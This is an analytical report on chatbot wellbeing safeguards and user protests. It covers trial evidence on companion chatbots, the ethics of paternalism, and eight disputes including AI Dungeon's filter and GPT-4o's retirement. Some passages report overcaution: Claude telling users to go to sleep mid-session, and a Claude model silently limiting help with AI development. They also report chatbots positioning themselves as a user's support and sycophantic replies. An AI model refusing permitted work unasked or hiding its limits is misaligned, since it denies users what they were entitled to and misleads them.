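As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao had restored its custom agents, or that regulators had relaxed the rule. Doubao's original notice had already included three months of access to old conversations, so that access was not a concession to the protests.

Protesters could not easily hold either the companies or the state responsible, because ByteDance could blame the rule and regulators could point out that they had not ordered Doubao to remove agents for adult users.

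Scholars were still asking for clearer rights in late November. In 法治日报's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), 崔靖梓 proposed letting users adjust the features that strengthen an emotional bond, which would give them some control without removing the companion. Even if ByteDance reopened the feature in Doubao, users might have to start again, because its notice said they could not recover their agents' data in the app after 15 October.

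## What the safeguards protect against and what users lose

Companies restricted chatbots because they thought some conversations were dangerous, but many users protested that the same conversations were helping them. Both could be right about different people. Judging a safeguard requires knowing how many people are at risk, how much the chatbot adds to that risk, how much it helps everyone else, and whether the safeguard changes any of this. Researchers have made some progress on the first three questions but very little on the effects of safeguards.

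### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of three problems in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages can be roughly converted into numbers of people.

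| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. The total would be 1.2 million if the groups overlapped as much as possible and almost 3 million if they didn't overlap at all.

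To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of conversation and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. The guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from patterns such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The labels describe what people typed and are not diagnoses. The count could mistakenly include a playwright working on a scene about suicide, and it would miss someone who hides their suicidal plans.

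The false alarms that affect safety routing can also distort these estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000, it would produce about five false alarms among 10,000 users. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is seven users in 10,000. If those seven came straight from such a detector, only about two would be real cases. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly, but it did not publish an error rate with them. The estimates are good evidence that many people talk to ChatGPT while in serious trouble, but the exact numbers could be far off.

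### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a randomised trial of chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

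The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The trial found no clear answer to the team's preregistered questions, which were about voice and topic and appear in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

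The March version also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier (β = 0.03), less sociable (β = −0.05) and more dependent on the chatbot (β = 0.10), after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. β is the expected change in the outcome for each unit of daily use. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer chats. The average participant also became very slightly less lonely over the month. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

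The participants were also unlike the people in these disputes. They averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. After a week, their mean score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. We can therefore learn little from the trial about someone who spends three hours a night with an AI companion.

### Trials of warmth, companionship and abstinence

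*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of warmth directly. The researchers made five versions of the same model, ranging from cold to warm, by adding a pattern of numbers called a steering vector to its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, described feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks of short weekday conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

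After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people given a warm version reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end of the month their interest in having an AI companion in future was also 6 points higher. The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. The team estimates that one extra person developed it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

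The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and by 0.04 on loneliness and social connection (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but very small average effects over a month. The study is the nearest thing to a test of replacing a warm model with a colder one, and it suggests that the choice makes little difference to the average person's health. But the participants started with a model they didn't know, and none of them had a familiar companion replaced.

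Other trials compared chatbots with different activities. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study of 296 first-term university students. For two weeks they texted a fellow student, talked to a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot eased bad moods, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that this study had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

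Some experiments do find benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that an AI companion can relieve loneliness about as well as contact with a person. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found that a single session with a purpose-built chatbot reduced distress a week later, compared with only filling in questionnaires. That chatbot challenged people's beliefs about their breakup, which is different from offering company every night. The comparison also can't show whether the chatbot worked better than a self-help book.

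The strongest evidence that stopping AI use helps people comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). In this experiment, people who stopped using AI became less lonely and socialised more than a control group who kept using it. Their working time did not change significantly. The result conflicts less with the other trials than it first appears to, because most of those added a few minutes of daily chatbot use, while this one removed people's existing AI use. It is still weak evidence for forced removal, because participants agreed to a temporary break from all AI, and people who depend on a companion may be the least likely to volunteer for that.

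### Studies of people who already use chatbots

Longer studies have followed people who chose to use chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. There was a very small indirect link, in which heavy users tended to remain heavy users, spent less time with people in person and reported lower wellbeing. Through this link, someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have wellbeing 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

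The direction of cause is also uncertain. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so a person who became depressed and stopped going out might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of the app's users, has the same problem. It found that users who disclosed more about themselves to a companion had lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) emphasises users with few social contacts.

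Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample was 2,149 people, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. People who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for social purposes, and people who increased such use later felt more isolated. But the second result came from a single question, and chatbot use did not predict any decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes another mixed result, from a study that combined social media posts with interviews.

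These studies suggest that a few weeks of moderate chatbot use has little effect, good or bad, on the average person's wellbeing. The evidence is stronger that a chatbot's warm manner makes people more attached to it. Nobody has run a long trial with people who were already deeply attached, the group most affected by the disputed safeguards.

### The missing test of a safeguard

No published study appears to have randomly assigned a safeguard to some users and measured whether they fared better than those without it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests in which automated graders checked whether replies to difficult prompts broke company policy. Between August and October 2025, GPT-5's score on emotional reliance rose from 51 to 98 per cent. This shows that the model got better at following OpenAI's rules, but the tests did not measure whether the new replies helped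 lonely users.

Some safeguards could make things worse, such as the reminder that a chatbot is not human, which the California and New York laws require. In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know this already. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge or tease them, so a reminder might strengthen the bond, or deepen the distress of someone with nobody else to talk to. The researchers have not tested this themselves, but lawmakers also lacked good evidence for the reminders.

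OpenAI could test safety routing by taking a group of consenting adults and turning off the rerouting of merely affectionate messages for a random half of them. It would keep the safeguard for anyone who may be in danger. After three months, it could compare the two halves' mood, sleep and time with friends. The results could settle much of the argument about emotional reliance, though they would not show whether routing saves lives.

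### Why numbers, lawsuits and thanks do not show cause

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that any claim of harm or benefit needs a comparison. OpenAI's estimates don't have one. Most people who ring a suicide helpline are in distress, but that doesn't mean the helpline caused it. Some of the 1.2 million people who discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT each week would have had the same plans without it. ChatGPT may have kept some of them alive and made others worse.

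We can learn more about individual cases from lawsuits, because they can reveal whole conversations. If a chatbot explained a method of suicide to someone who had said he wanted to die, that was a serious failure regardless of the average effect of chatbots. But families sue after the worst outcomes, so we can't infer from the number of suits how common such outcomes are. It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise, which is why Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts matter to OpenAI's defence.

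Grateful testimonials have the opposite bias, because people who died can't write them. Even honest users can credit a chatbot for a recovery that would have happened anyway. A man who starts confiding in a chatbot during the worst week of his divorce will probably feel better three months later, whether or not the chatbot helped. The same problem affects the improvements that users recalled in the #keep4o survey.

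Current trials are too small to detect rare disasters. If none of 981 participants came to serious harm in a month, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 330, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Among 800 million users, that would be 2.4 million people. A chatbot could therefore contribute to many deaths, or prevent many, without any trial so far detecting it.

### Mill, Feinberg and the two kinds of paternalism

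Companies have to decide before this evidence arrives, and philosophers have long debated how to make such decisions. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict adults' freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. But he thought a bystander could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly.

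Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted interference with a dangerous choice that is substantially involuntary (soft paternalism), but not with a voluntary one (hard paternalism). He also accepted brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary. In his view, the graver and less reversible the harm, the more certain others should be that the choice is voluntary.

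Mill was concerned with coercion by society and Feinberg with the criminal law. OpenAI punishes nobody when it withdraws a model, and it has no general duty to sell one. The objection to its safeguards is therefore less serious than an objection to a ban, but it still matters because many GPT-4o users saw no substitute for the model.

### The case for leaving adults to choose

One argument for autonomy is that adults are entitled to their own comforts and usually know their own lives best. A nurse who talks to Replika after a shift knows whether she is avoiding her friends or is just tired of talking to people. The trials found no average harm large enough to justify a company overruling her. A defender of safeguards can reply that the company has seen millions of conversations and may recognise a pattern that often precedes trouble. That is a good reason to tell her about the pattern, but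 a much weaker reason to decide for her as long as she can still think about what she has been told.

Another argument is that removing a companion is itself harmful. De Freitas and colleagues found signs of grief after Replika introduced its filter, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues relate such experiences to ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. Do and colleagues studied the effect more broadly, using posts in Reddit communities around the time of 19 changes to chatbots. The odds that a post contained anxious language rose by about 10 per cent immediately after a typical change. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 11 per cent, though the uncertainty interval included no change. If 1 in 100 posts had contained suicidal language before, about 1.1 in 100 would afterwards. The increase was larger when a change removed something that had sustained the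 relationship.

These are changes in language, and no one knows whether more people came to harm. The harm of removing a model is a strong argument for doing it carefully, but it doesn't oblige a company to run the model for ever. If attachment makes removal painful, waiting usually makes it more painful, and a company that could never withdraw a product its users loved would have a strong incentive to make the next one as hard to leave as possible.

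Users also object that calling their attachment unhealthy is disrespectful. De Freitas himself told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance is consistent with this in principle, since it is based on harm to the person's life, but the company's published example doesn't show any. The user says only that they like talking to AIs more than to real people, which many shy people could have written, and ChatGPT responds that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them.

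One defence of the safeguards is that a precaution doesn't have to imply a diagnosis, just as a barman can offer a regular some water without calling him an alcoholic. The defence is convincing when the safeguard is a gentle question. It is much less convincing when the company silently switches users to another model, because they never get a chance to say that the company has misjudged them.

### The case for protecting them

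The most widely accepted argument for protection concerns people who can't think clearly at the time. Someone in a manic episode may feel certain of a plan that would horrify him a month later, and suicide can't be undone. Mill and Feinberg would both allow some interference in these cases. A chatbot may also contribute to the problem. Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop, supported by cases, in which a chatbot's tendency to agree and a vulnerable person's existing beliefs reinforce each other while the person becomes more isolated. If they are right, the user's trust in the chatbot is sometimes a symptom.

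However, most grieving, frightened or depressed adults can still decide whom they want to talk to, and a classifier that reads one message is poorly equipped to identify those who cannot. Impaired judgment can justify switching someone to another model during a crisis, but it does not justify removing their access to the first model when they are well.

The product may also have created the preference it satisfies. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using a warm model for a month made people want AI companionship more, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, and the team estimated that typical commercial models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level. If a company trains a chatbot to be appealing and then cites users' devotion as proof that it serves them, that devotion is partly a result of the training.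 Mill saw a similar problem in the drink trade. He thought dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that could justify restricting them, even though adults were free to drink.

But friends, teachers and favourite songs also create preferences, and nobody thinks those are worthless. Cold models create them too, since people in the trial who talked to the cold versions found them more engaging as the weeks passed. Replacing GPT-4o with a cooler model therefore wouldn't solve OpenAI's problem, because users would get used to that model too. The effect of warmth was also only 6 points out of 100, too small to explain most of anyone's devotion.

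A better test is whether a person still wants the companion after time away from it, knowing how the company designed it. Many GPT-4o campaigners would pass, because they still wanted the model eight months after it was gone. That isn't conclusive, since people can spend years missing something that was bad for them. We would also want to know how their lives had gone with and without it. So if a company's product has shaped what its users want, the company should be less confident that it is serving them, but this doesn't show that it knows better than they do.

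The remaining argument is that a few severe harms can outweigh any number of mild benefits. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are. Likewise, if a safeguard saved even 1 in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, it would save 120 lives, which would justify a great deal of annoyance.

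The argument is weaker for chatbots than in Scanlon's example, where cutting the broadcast certainly saves the man and the viewers miss only part of a match. Nobody has measured how many people a chatbot safeguard saves, and some of the people who lose a companion may be in as much danger as those the safeguard protects. The argument is most persuasive for measures that take little from users and that a company can reverse if they fail.

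On present evidence, there is a strong case for intervening briefly, with the user's knowledge, when there are real signs of danger. The case for permanently removing a model or feature from all adults solely to protect them is weak. A company may have other good reasons for removing it, such as cost, but it should then state them.

### A man who asks not to be rerouted

An invented case shows where the two sides disagree. Gareth, a 52-year-old bus driver whose wife died in March, pays for a model he chose and talks to it after late shifts. One night in November he writes, "I can't see the point of another winter. And don't fob me off with the other one, or I'll just log off."

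Someone defending Gareth's autonomy would point out that he is an adult who understands rerouting and has plainly refused it. Plenty of widowers dread the winter without wanting to die. Those who favor protection would answer that if he is suicidal, his refusal may be part of the crisis. People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, as Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*.

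Feinberg's approach would be to find out first whether Gareth is suicidal. The chosen model could say, "I won't pass you on without telling you. Are you thinking about killing yourself, or does the winter just look very long?" If Gareth says the evenings are the problem and he has already bought seed potatoes for spring, his wish should stand. If he says he has a plan for tonight, the company has good reason to overrule him, provided the other model would help more.

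Whether OpenAI's newer model helps Gareth depends partly on whether he keeps using it. Clinicians found that it gave 52 per cent fewer bad replies about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o would answer 40 out of 100 people like Gareth badly, and the same reduction applied, the newer model would answer about 19 badly and 81 well. But if more than about a quarter of the 100 logged off when the voice changed, fewer than 60 would get a good answer, compared with 60 from GPT-4o. OpenAI could learn more about the safeguard by counting how many people leave after a switch than by testing the replies again.

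Most current chatbots would handle Gareth's refusal poorly. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral to outside help. All the chatbots suggested help at the start. The least persistent almost always stopped suggesting it at the first refusal, while the most persistent continued through nearly all ten refusals. Those that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. In all five comparisons between versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. The tests used the developer interface without extra instructions, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

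Only 2 per cent of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. That might be the most useful question to ask Gareth, who may have rung a helpline in April and spent twenty minutes on hold. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience chatbot refusals, avoided the American crisis line because it had checked their location. Clinicians in the same study recognised that redirecting someone for their own protection can feel like abandonment. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself harm a person in severe distress, though it does not measure this harm.

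Gareth's request would deserve more weight if he had made it when he was calm, because nobody could then attribute it to a crisis. Even then, the company should not have to honor it when he says he has a suicide plan. At all other times, including when he is sad, he should be able to talk to the model he chose.

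## What made companies reverse and what did not

Users of Replika and GPT-4o got back some of what they had lost, but Character.AI's teenagers and the users of China's custom agents did not. Two smaller disputes help separate the possible reasons for this difference. In 2021 a supplier pushed the game AI Dungeon into filtering its players' stories, and in 2025 Claude users protested against a safeguard that was only a few paragraphs of text.

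### The AI Dungeon filter, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah start-up, launched it in December 2019. In July 2020 the company added GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and players paid $10 a month for that version, according to Publishers Weekly (2020).

In spring 2021, OpenAI discovered that some players were using Latitude's game to generate sexual stories about children, and it told Latitude to act. According to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI might otherwise shut it down. The filter is only loosely a wellbeing safeguard, because it targeted a type of content rather than players' mental health, but the protest against it closely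 resembled later ones.

Latitude began testing its own filter on 26 April without telling players. It soon flagged innocent stories. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that the phrase "8-year-old laptop" could trigger it. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player whose character was a mother said the game wouldn't let her hug her children before work. Staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Many players accepted the ban on sexual content involving children but objected to staff reading their stories. One player, who had used the game to deal with childhood sexual abuse, compared the reading to discovering a camera hidden in the bedroom.

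The game's Google Play rating fell from a peak of 4.8 to 2.6, and Utah Business reported that Latitude had not addressed the complaints three weeks later. In late May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor labelling data for one of OpenAI's vendors, and says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge.

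In August, about 16 weeks after the test began, Latitude stopped reviewing private stories. It also made a new arrangement with OpenAI, described in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. When OpenAI's filter flagged a player's message, one of Latitude's own models would answer it, more slowly, so that the game could continue. This helped AI Dungeon's players, who had previously received no answer when the filter flagged a message, but ChatGPT's users resented a similar switch between models four years later.

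Latitude has since apologised for banning some players by mistake, in some cases for text that the model had written. It also changed its main supplier. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) attributes the move to running costs and to OpenAI's rules on violence, which were a poor fit for a game about sword fights. AI21 Labs was the new supplier, however, and was advertising itself. Under the later rules in Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, private single-player stories are no longer reviewed by anyone, and nothing in them can lead to a ban. The model still has limits on sexual content involving children, which OpenAI had asked Latitude to prohibit.

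### Reminders in long Claude conversations, 2025

A model can drift from its instructions during a long chat. In 2025, Anthropic tried to prevent this with the long-conversation reminder, a block of text that it added to the end of a user's message once a chat in the Claude app had grown long. In the reminder, Anthropic told Claude to leave out praise, examine the user's ideas critically, watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, and break off a roleplay if the user seemed confused about what Claude was.

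Showing reminders in long conversations made some sense because delusions can build up over many messages, but length is a crude signal. A student on her ninetieth message about her dissertation could get the same reminder as a man who believed he had discovered a new law of physics.

In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald objects most to users being able to read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning. He compares this to hearing a restaurant manager tell the waiter to be suspicious of a customer who has stayed too long. One user he quotes said that every long conversation turned into a discussion of the reminders. Fitzgerald describes severe psychological harm, but his evidence is a handful of such reports.

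His main remedy was for safeguards to work out of sight, nearly the opposite of what GPT-4o's users wanted when they asked for "no hidden switches". He also asked for consent and an opt-out, but it is hard to see how a company could offer either for a safeguard it conceals.

It is hard to establish what Anthropic changed. Codependent AI, a blog about relationships with AI, relays reports that Anthropic softened the reminders after a petition in late 2025, but says the reminders still appeared in April 2026. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a change. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version of the core instructions for current models, and Willison found that crucial parts of Claude's instructions remain unpublished. At most, users got a partial change, and nothing shows that the petition caused it.

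A related complaint followed in 2026, when Claude began telling people to go to bed, sometimes in the morning. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood why. Noqta (2026) attributes the habit to Claude's wellbeing instructions and the reminder. It quotes an Anthropic employee who called it "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models.

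### Eight disputes compared

In the table below, commercial weight is a rough judgement of how much revenue a company could lose if the protesters left. The time to a response starts on the day the change took effect.

| Dispute | Who forced the change | Who was affected | Notice | Protesters' commercial weight | Cost of undoing it | Time to a response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
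| AI Dungeon's filter, 2021 | OpenAI, as supplier | All players | None | High: subscribers, with a rival emerging | High: possible loss of the supplier | 1 day to explain, 16 weeks to change | Partial |
| Replika's filter, 2023 | Luka, around the time of an Italian order | Users worldwide | None | High: many subscribers came for romance | Low: one filter | 7 weeks | Full for older accounts, none for new ones |
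| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT's consumer users | None | High: subscribers, in launch week | Low: the model was still running | 1 day | Temporary, for paying users |
| Claude's reminders, 2025 | Anthropic | People in long chats | None known | Unclear | Low: a block of text | Months, if at all | Partial at most |
| Safety routing, September 2025 | OpenAI, after a lawsuit | People writing about sensitive or emotional topics | Nearly 4 weeks, in general terms | Medium: subscribers | Low to run, high legally | Days, to defend it | None |
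| Character.AI's ban, November 2025 | Character.AI, under legal and political pressure | Under-18s | 27 days | Low: few could pay much | Low to run, high legally | No concession | None |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | OpenAI | Mostly subscribers | 15 days | Low: a small share of users | Moderate to run, high legally | No concession | None |
| Doubao's and Qwen's agents, July 2026 | The companies, facing a state rule | All users of the agents | 6 to 12 days | Low: mostly free users | High: compliance with the rule | No concession | None |

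### Leaving, complaining and attachment

Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice also helps explain which protesters had power. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that complaints carry more weight when the company believes the people making them might leave.

Adult subscribers can cancel, so a company that ignores them risks losing revenue. When a free user leaves, the company may lose some advertising income or a future subscription, but it also saves the cost of answering his prompts. Minors have even less leverage. A teenager's threat to leave Character.AI over the ban would have put little pressure on the company, because it had already asked teenagers to do roughly that.

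AI Dungeon's players could leave fairly easily, because they could start a new story with another model. A rival called NovelAI was building on a model outside OpenAI's control. According to Utah Business, NovelAI's Discord server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the company had released even an early test version.

Attachment makes leaving harder. Hirschman thought loyalty could help a company in trouble, because loyal customers stay and push for improvements when others would leave. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* summarises research on social media platforms, which similarly finds that users are more likely to organise protests when a company decides alone, gives them few ways to be heard and is hard to leave. GPT-4o's users faced all three conditions.

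The same attachment weakens users' bargaining position. A company can guess that they won't cancel while their companion is still available in its app. Once the companion is gone, they have little reason to stay, but by then the company has probably accepted losing them. The cancellation strike that GPT-4o's defenders called for in February 2026 resembled what Hirschman described as a boycott, in which customers leave temporarily and promise to return if the company gives way. OpenAI had already decided to do without the model, so it may also have been prepared to lose some of the users who were loyal to it.

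### Revenue, legal exposure and running costs

Revenue helps explain why Luka gave way. Replika's 250,000 subscriptions were worth about $17.5 million a year at the standard price, and many subscribers wanted romance. GPT-4o's users may have brought in more, $96 million a year if 400,000 of them each paid $20 a month, but OpenAI could lose that much far more easily than Luka could lose the subscribers who wanted romance.

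The revenue explanation is weakest for safety routing. The routing angered many paying users seven weeks after a similar group had persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, yet OpenAI kept it and still applied it to paying adults a year later. If the threat of cancellations was enough to make OpenAI restore a model in August, it should have been enough to make the company offer at least an opt-out in September.

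Legal exposure can explain the difference, because Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI between the two decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI restored what it had withdrawn while families were suing it over deaths. The Chinese companies also faced regulators who could order them to stop a service. Replika fits this explanation worst, because Luka brought back erotic roleplay while the Italian case was still open, apparently without checking the ages of the users who regained it. The order covered only Italy, so Luka risked less than OpenAI later did, but a company guided mainly by legal caution would have waited.

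The cost of keeping an old version running matters most when users want a whole model back. It helps explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4o for only six months after restoring it. It explains least well why Character.AI refused to let teenagers back into open-ended chat. Adults had kept using that feature throughout, so the company had no old version to maintain, and readmitting teenagers would have required more computing power but no separate product.

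Legal exposure was probably the main factor in whether a company would consider reversing at all, while revenue and running costs affected how quickly it acted and who benefited. The AI Dungeon case suggests that a supplier can constrain a company in the same way as legal risk. Latitude, AI Dungeon's developer, was losing customers within days, but it relaxed the filter only after OpenAI agreed, because losing its main model would have been worse than losing some of its players.

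The fastest reversal in the table is weak evidence about safeguards, because OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o probably wasn't a safeguard. Companies also back down over ordinary product changes. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, and restored the old default 34 days later after users complained. Nobody's safety depended on that setting, so Anthropic could give its customers what they wanted.

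### Why eight cases cannot establish causes

Three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways, so eight disputes would give at best one example of each combination. In practice the factors overlap. Character.AI's teenage users had little money and also exposed the company to its most serious lawsuits, so either revenue or legal exposure could explain its refusal. Separating the two would require a dispute involving minors who brought in a lot of money, and the table has none.

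Comparisons within a single case give somewhat better evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers but not for free users, although both groups had lost the model on the same day and the legal position was the same. This suggests that money influenced the decision, but not specifically that OpenAI feared cancellations. It may have reasoned that subscribers were covering the cost of the model and free users were not.

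The disputes aren't independent either, because OpenAI made three of the eight decisions and forced a fourth, and its users learned from each dispute. The results also depend on when they are judged. In September 2025, GPT-4o's return would have counted as a user victory with no end date.

A larger problem is that these cases are in the table because people complained about them publicly. Cases leave little trace when a company quickly and quietly corrects a bad filter, or when users accept a restriction without complaint. If most of the missing cases are quick corrections, the table makes companies look more stubborn than they are, but if most are restrictions that nobody fought, it makes protest look more common and more effective than it is.

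Visible grief does not always lead to a dispute of this kind. In August 2025, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3, which the company had shut off about two months after announcing its retirement, according to Platformer. The notice may have helped prevent a campaign on the scale of #keep4o, but that can't be tested by comparing only high-profile disputes. Users have since petitioned Anthropic to keep another model, as IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* reports.

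A better study would use release notes to list every restriction that a group of apps introduced, whether or not anyone complained. It would also need data on each company's cancellations and the legal advice the company received before deciding whether to keep each restriction.

### Reversals and changes to later policy

A reversal gives the affected users back what they had. Users with older Replika accounts got one, as did ChatGPT subscribers in August 2025, though theirs was temporary. AI Dungeon's response was partly a reversal, because it made private stories private again.

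GPT-5's warmer tone and ChatGPT's personality controls were not reversals, because someone who missed GPT-4o still couldn't use it. OpenAI's longer notice before retiring later models helped the users of those models. AI Dungeon's later choice of three content levels, which Latitude compares to film ratings, was also a new policy. Such changes can benefit more people than a reversal, but they are harder to credit to a protest because a company may have been planning them anyway and can make them without admitting that its original decision was wrong.

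A company can also stop hiding a safeguard without removing it. In June 2026, users discovered that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could limit its help with developing advanced AI models without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, but did not remove it, according to Willison (2026). This was not a wellbeing safeguard, but the same concession would have answered one of the main complaints about safety routing.

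OpenAI had promised something similar during the August 2025 protest, when Altman said ChatGPT would begin to show which model was answering, Platformer reported. But when safety routing began the following month, users still had to ask. A policy change is therefore worth less to users if nobody has settled which cases it covers.

### Whether fear of backlash delays safeguards

Protests could also do harm if companies avoid safeguards that users need. The clearest evidence of this kind of trade-off comes from Anthropic's account of how it protects users' wellbeing. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to push back more strongly against users, but found in testing that this could feel excessive, and it reduced the tendency in the larger Opus 4.5.

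Anthropic then gave both models old conversations in which earlier versions of Claude might have been too flattering, to see whether they would change course. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10 per cent. Anthropic thinks the reduced pushback probably explains Opus's low score. The company had weakened this protective behaviour partly because it expected users to dislike it.

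The consequences may have been small. The test is unusually hard because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. In simulated conversations that started afresh, Opus 4.5 was much less flattering than its predecessor. In a similar test with real conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles, it responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time. The gentler manner therefore did not prevent it from changing course when the danger was more serious. Anthropic was also responding to how the model felt to use, rather than to fear of an organised campaign.

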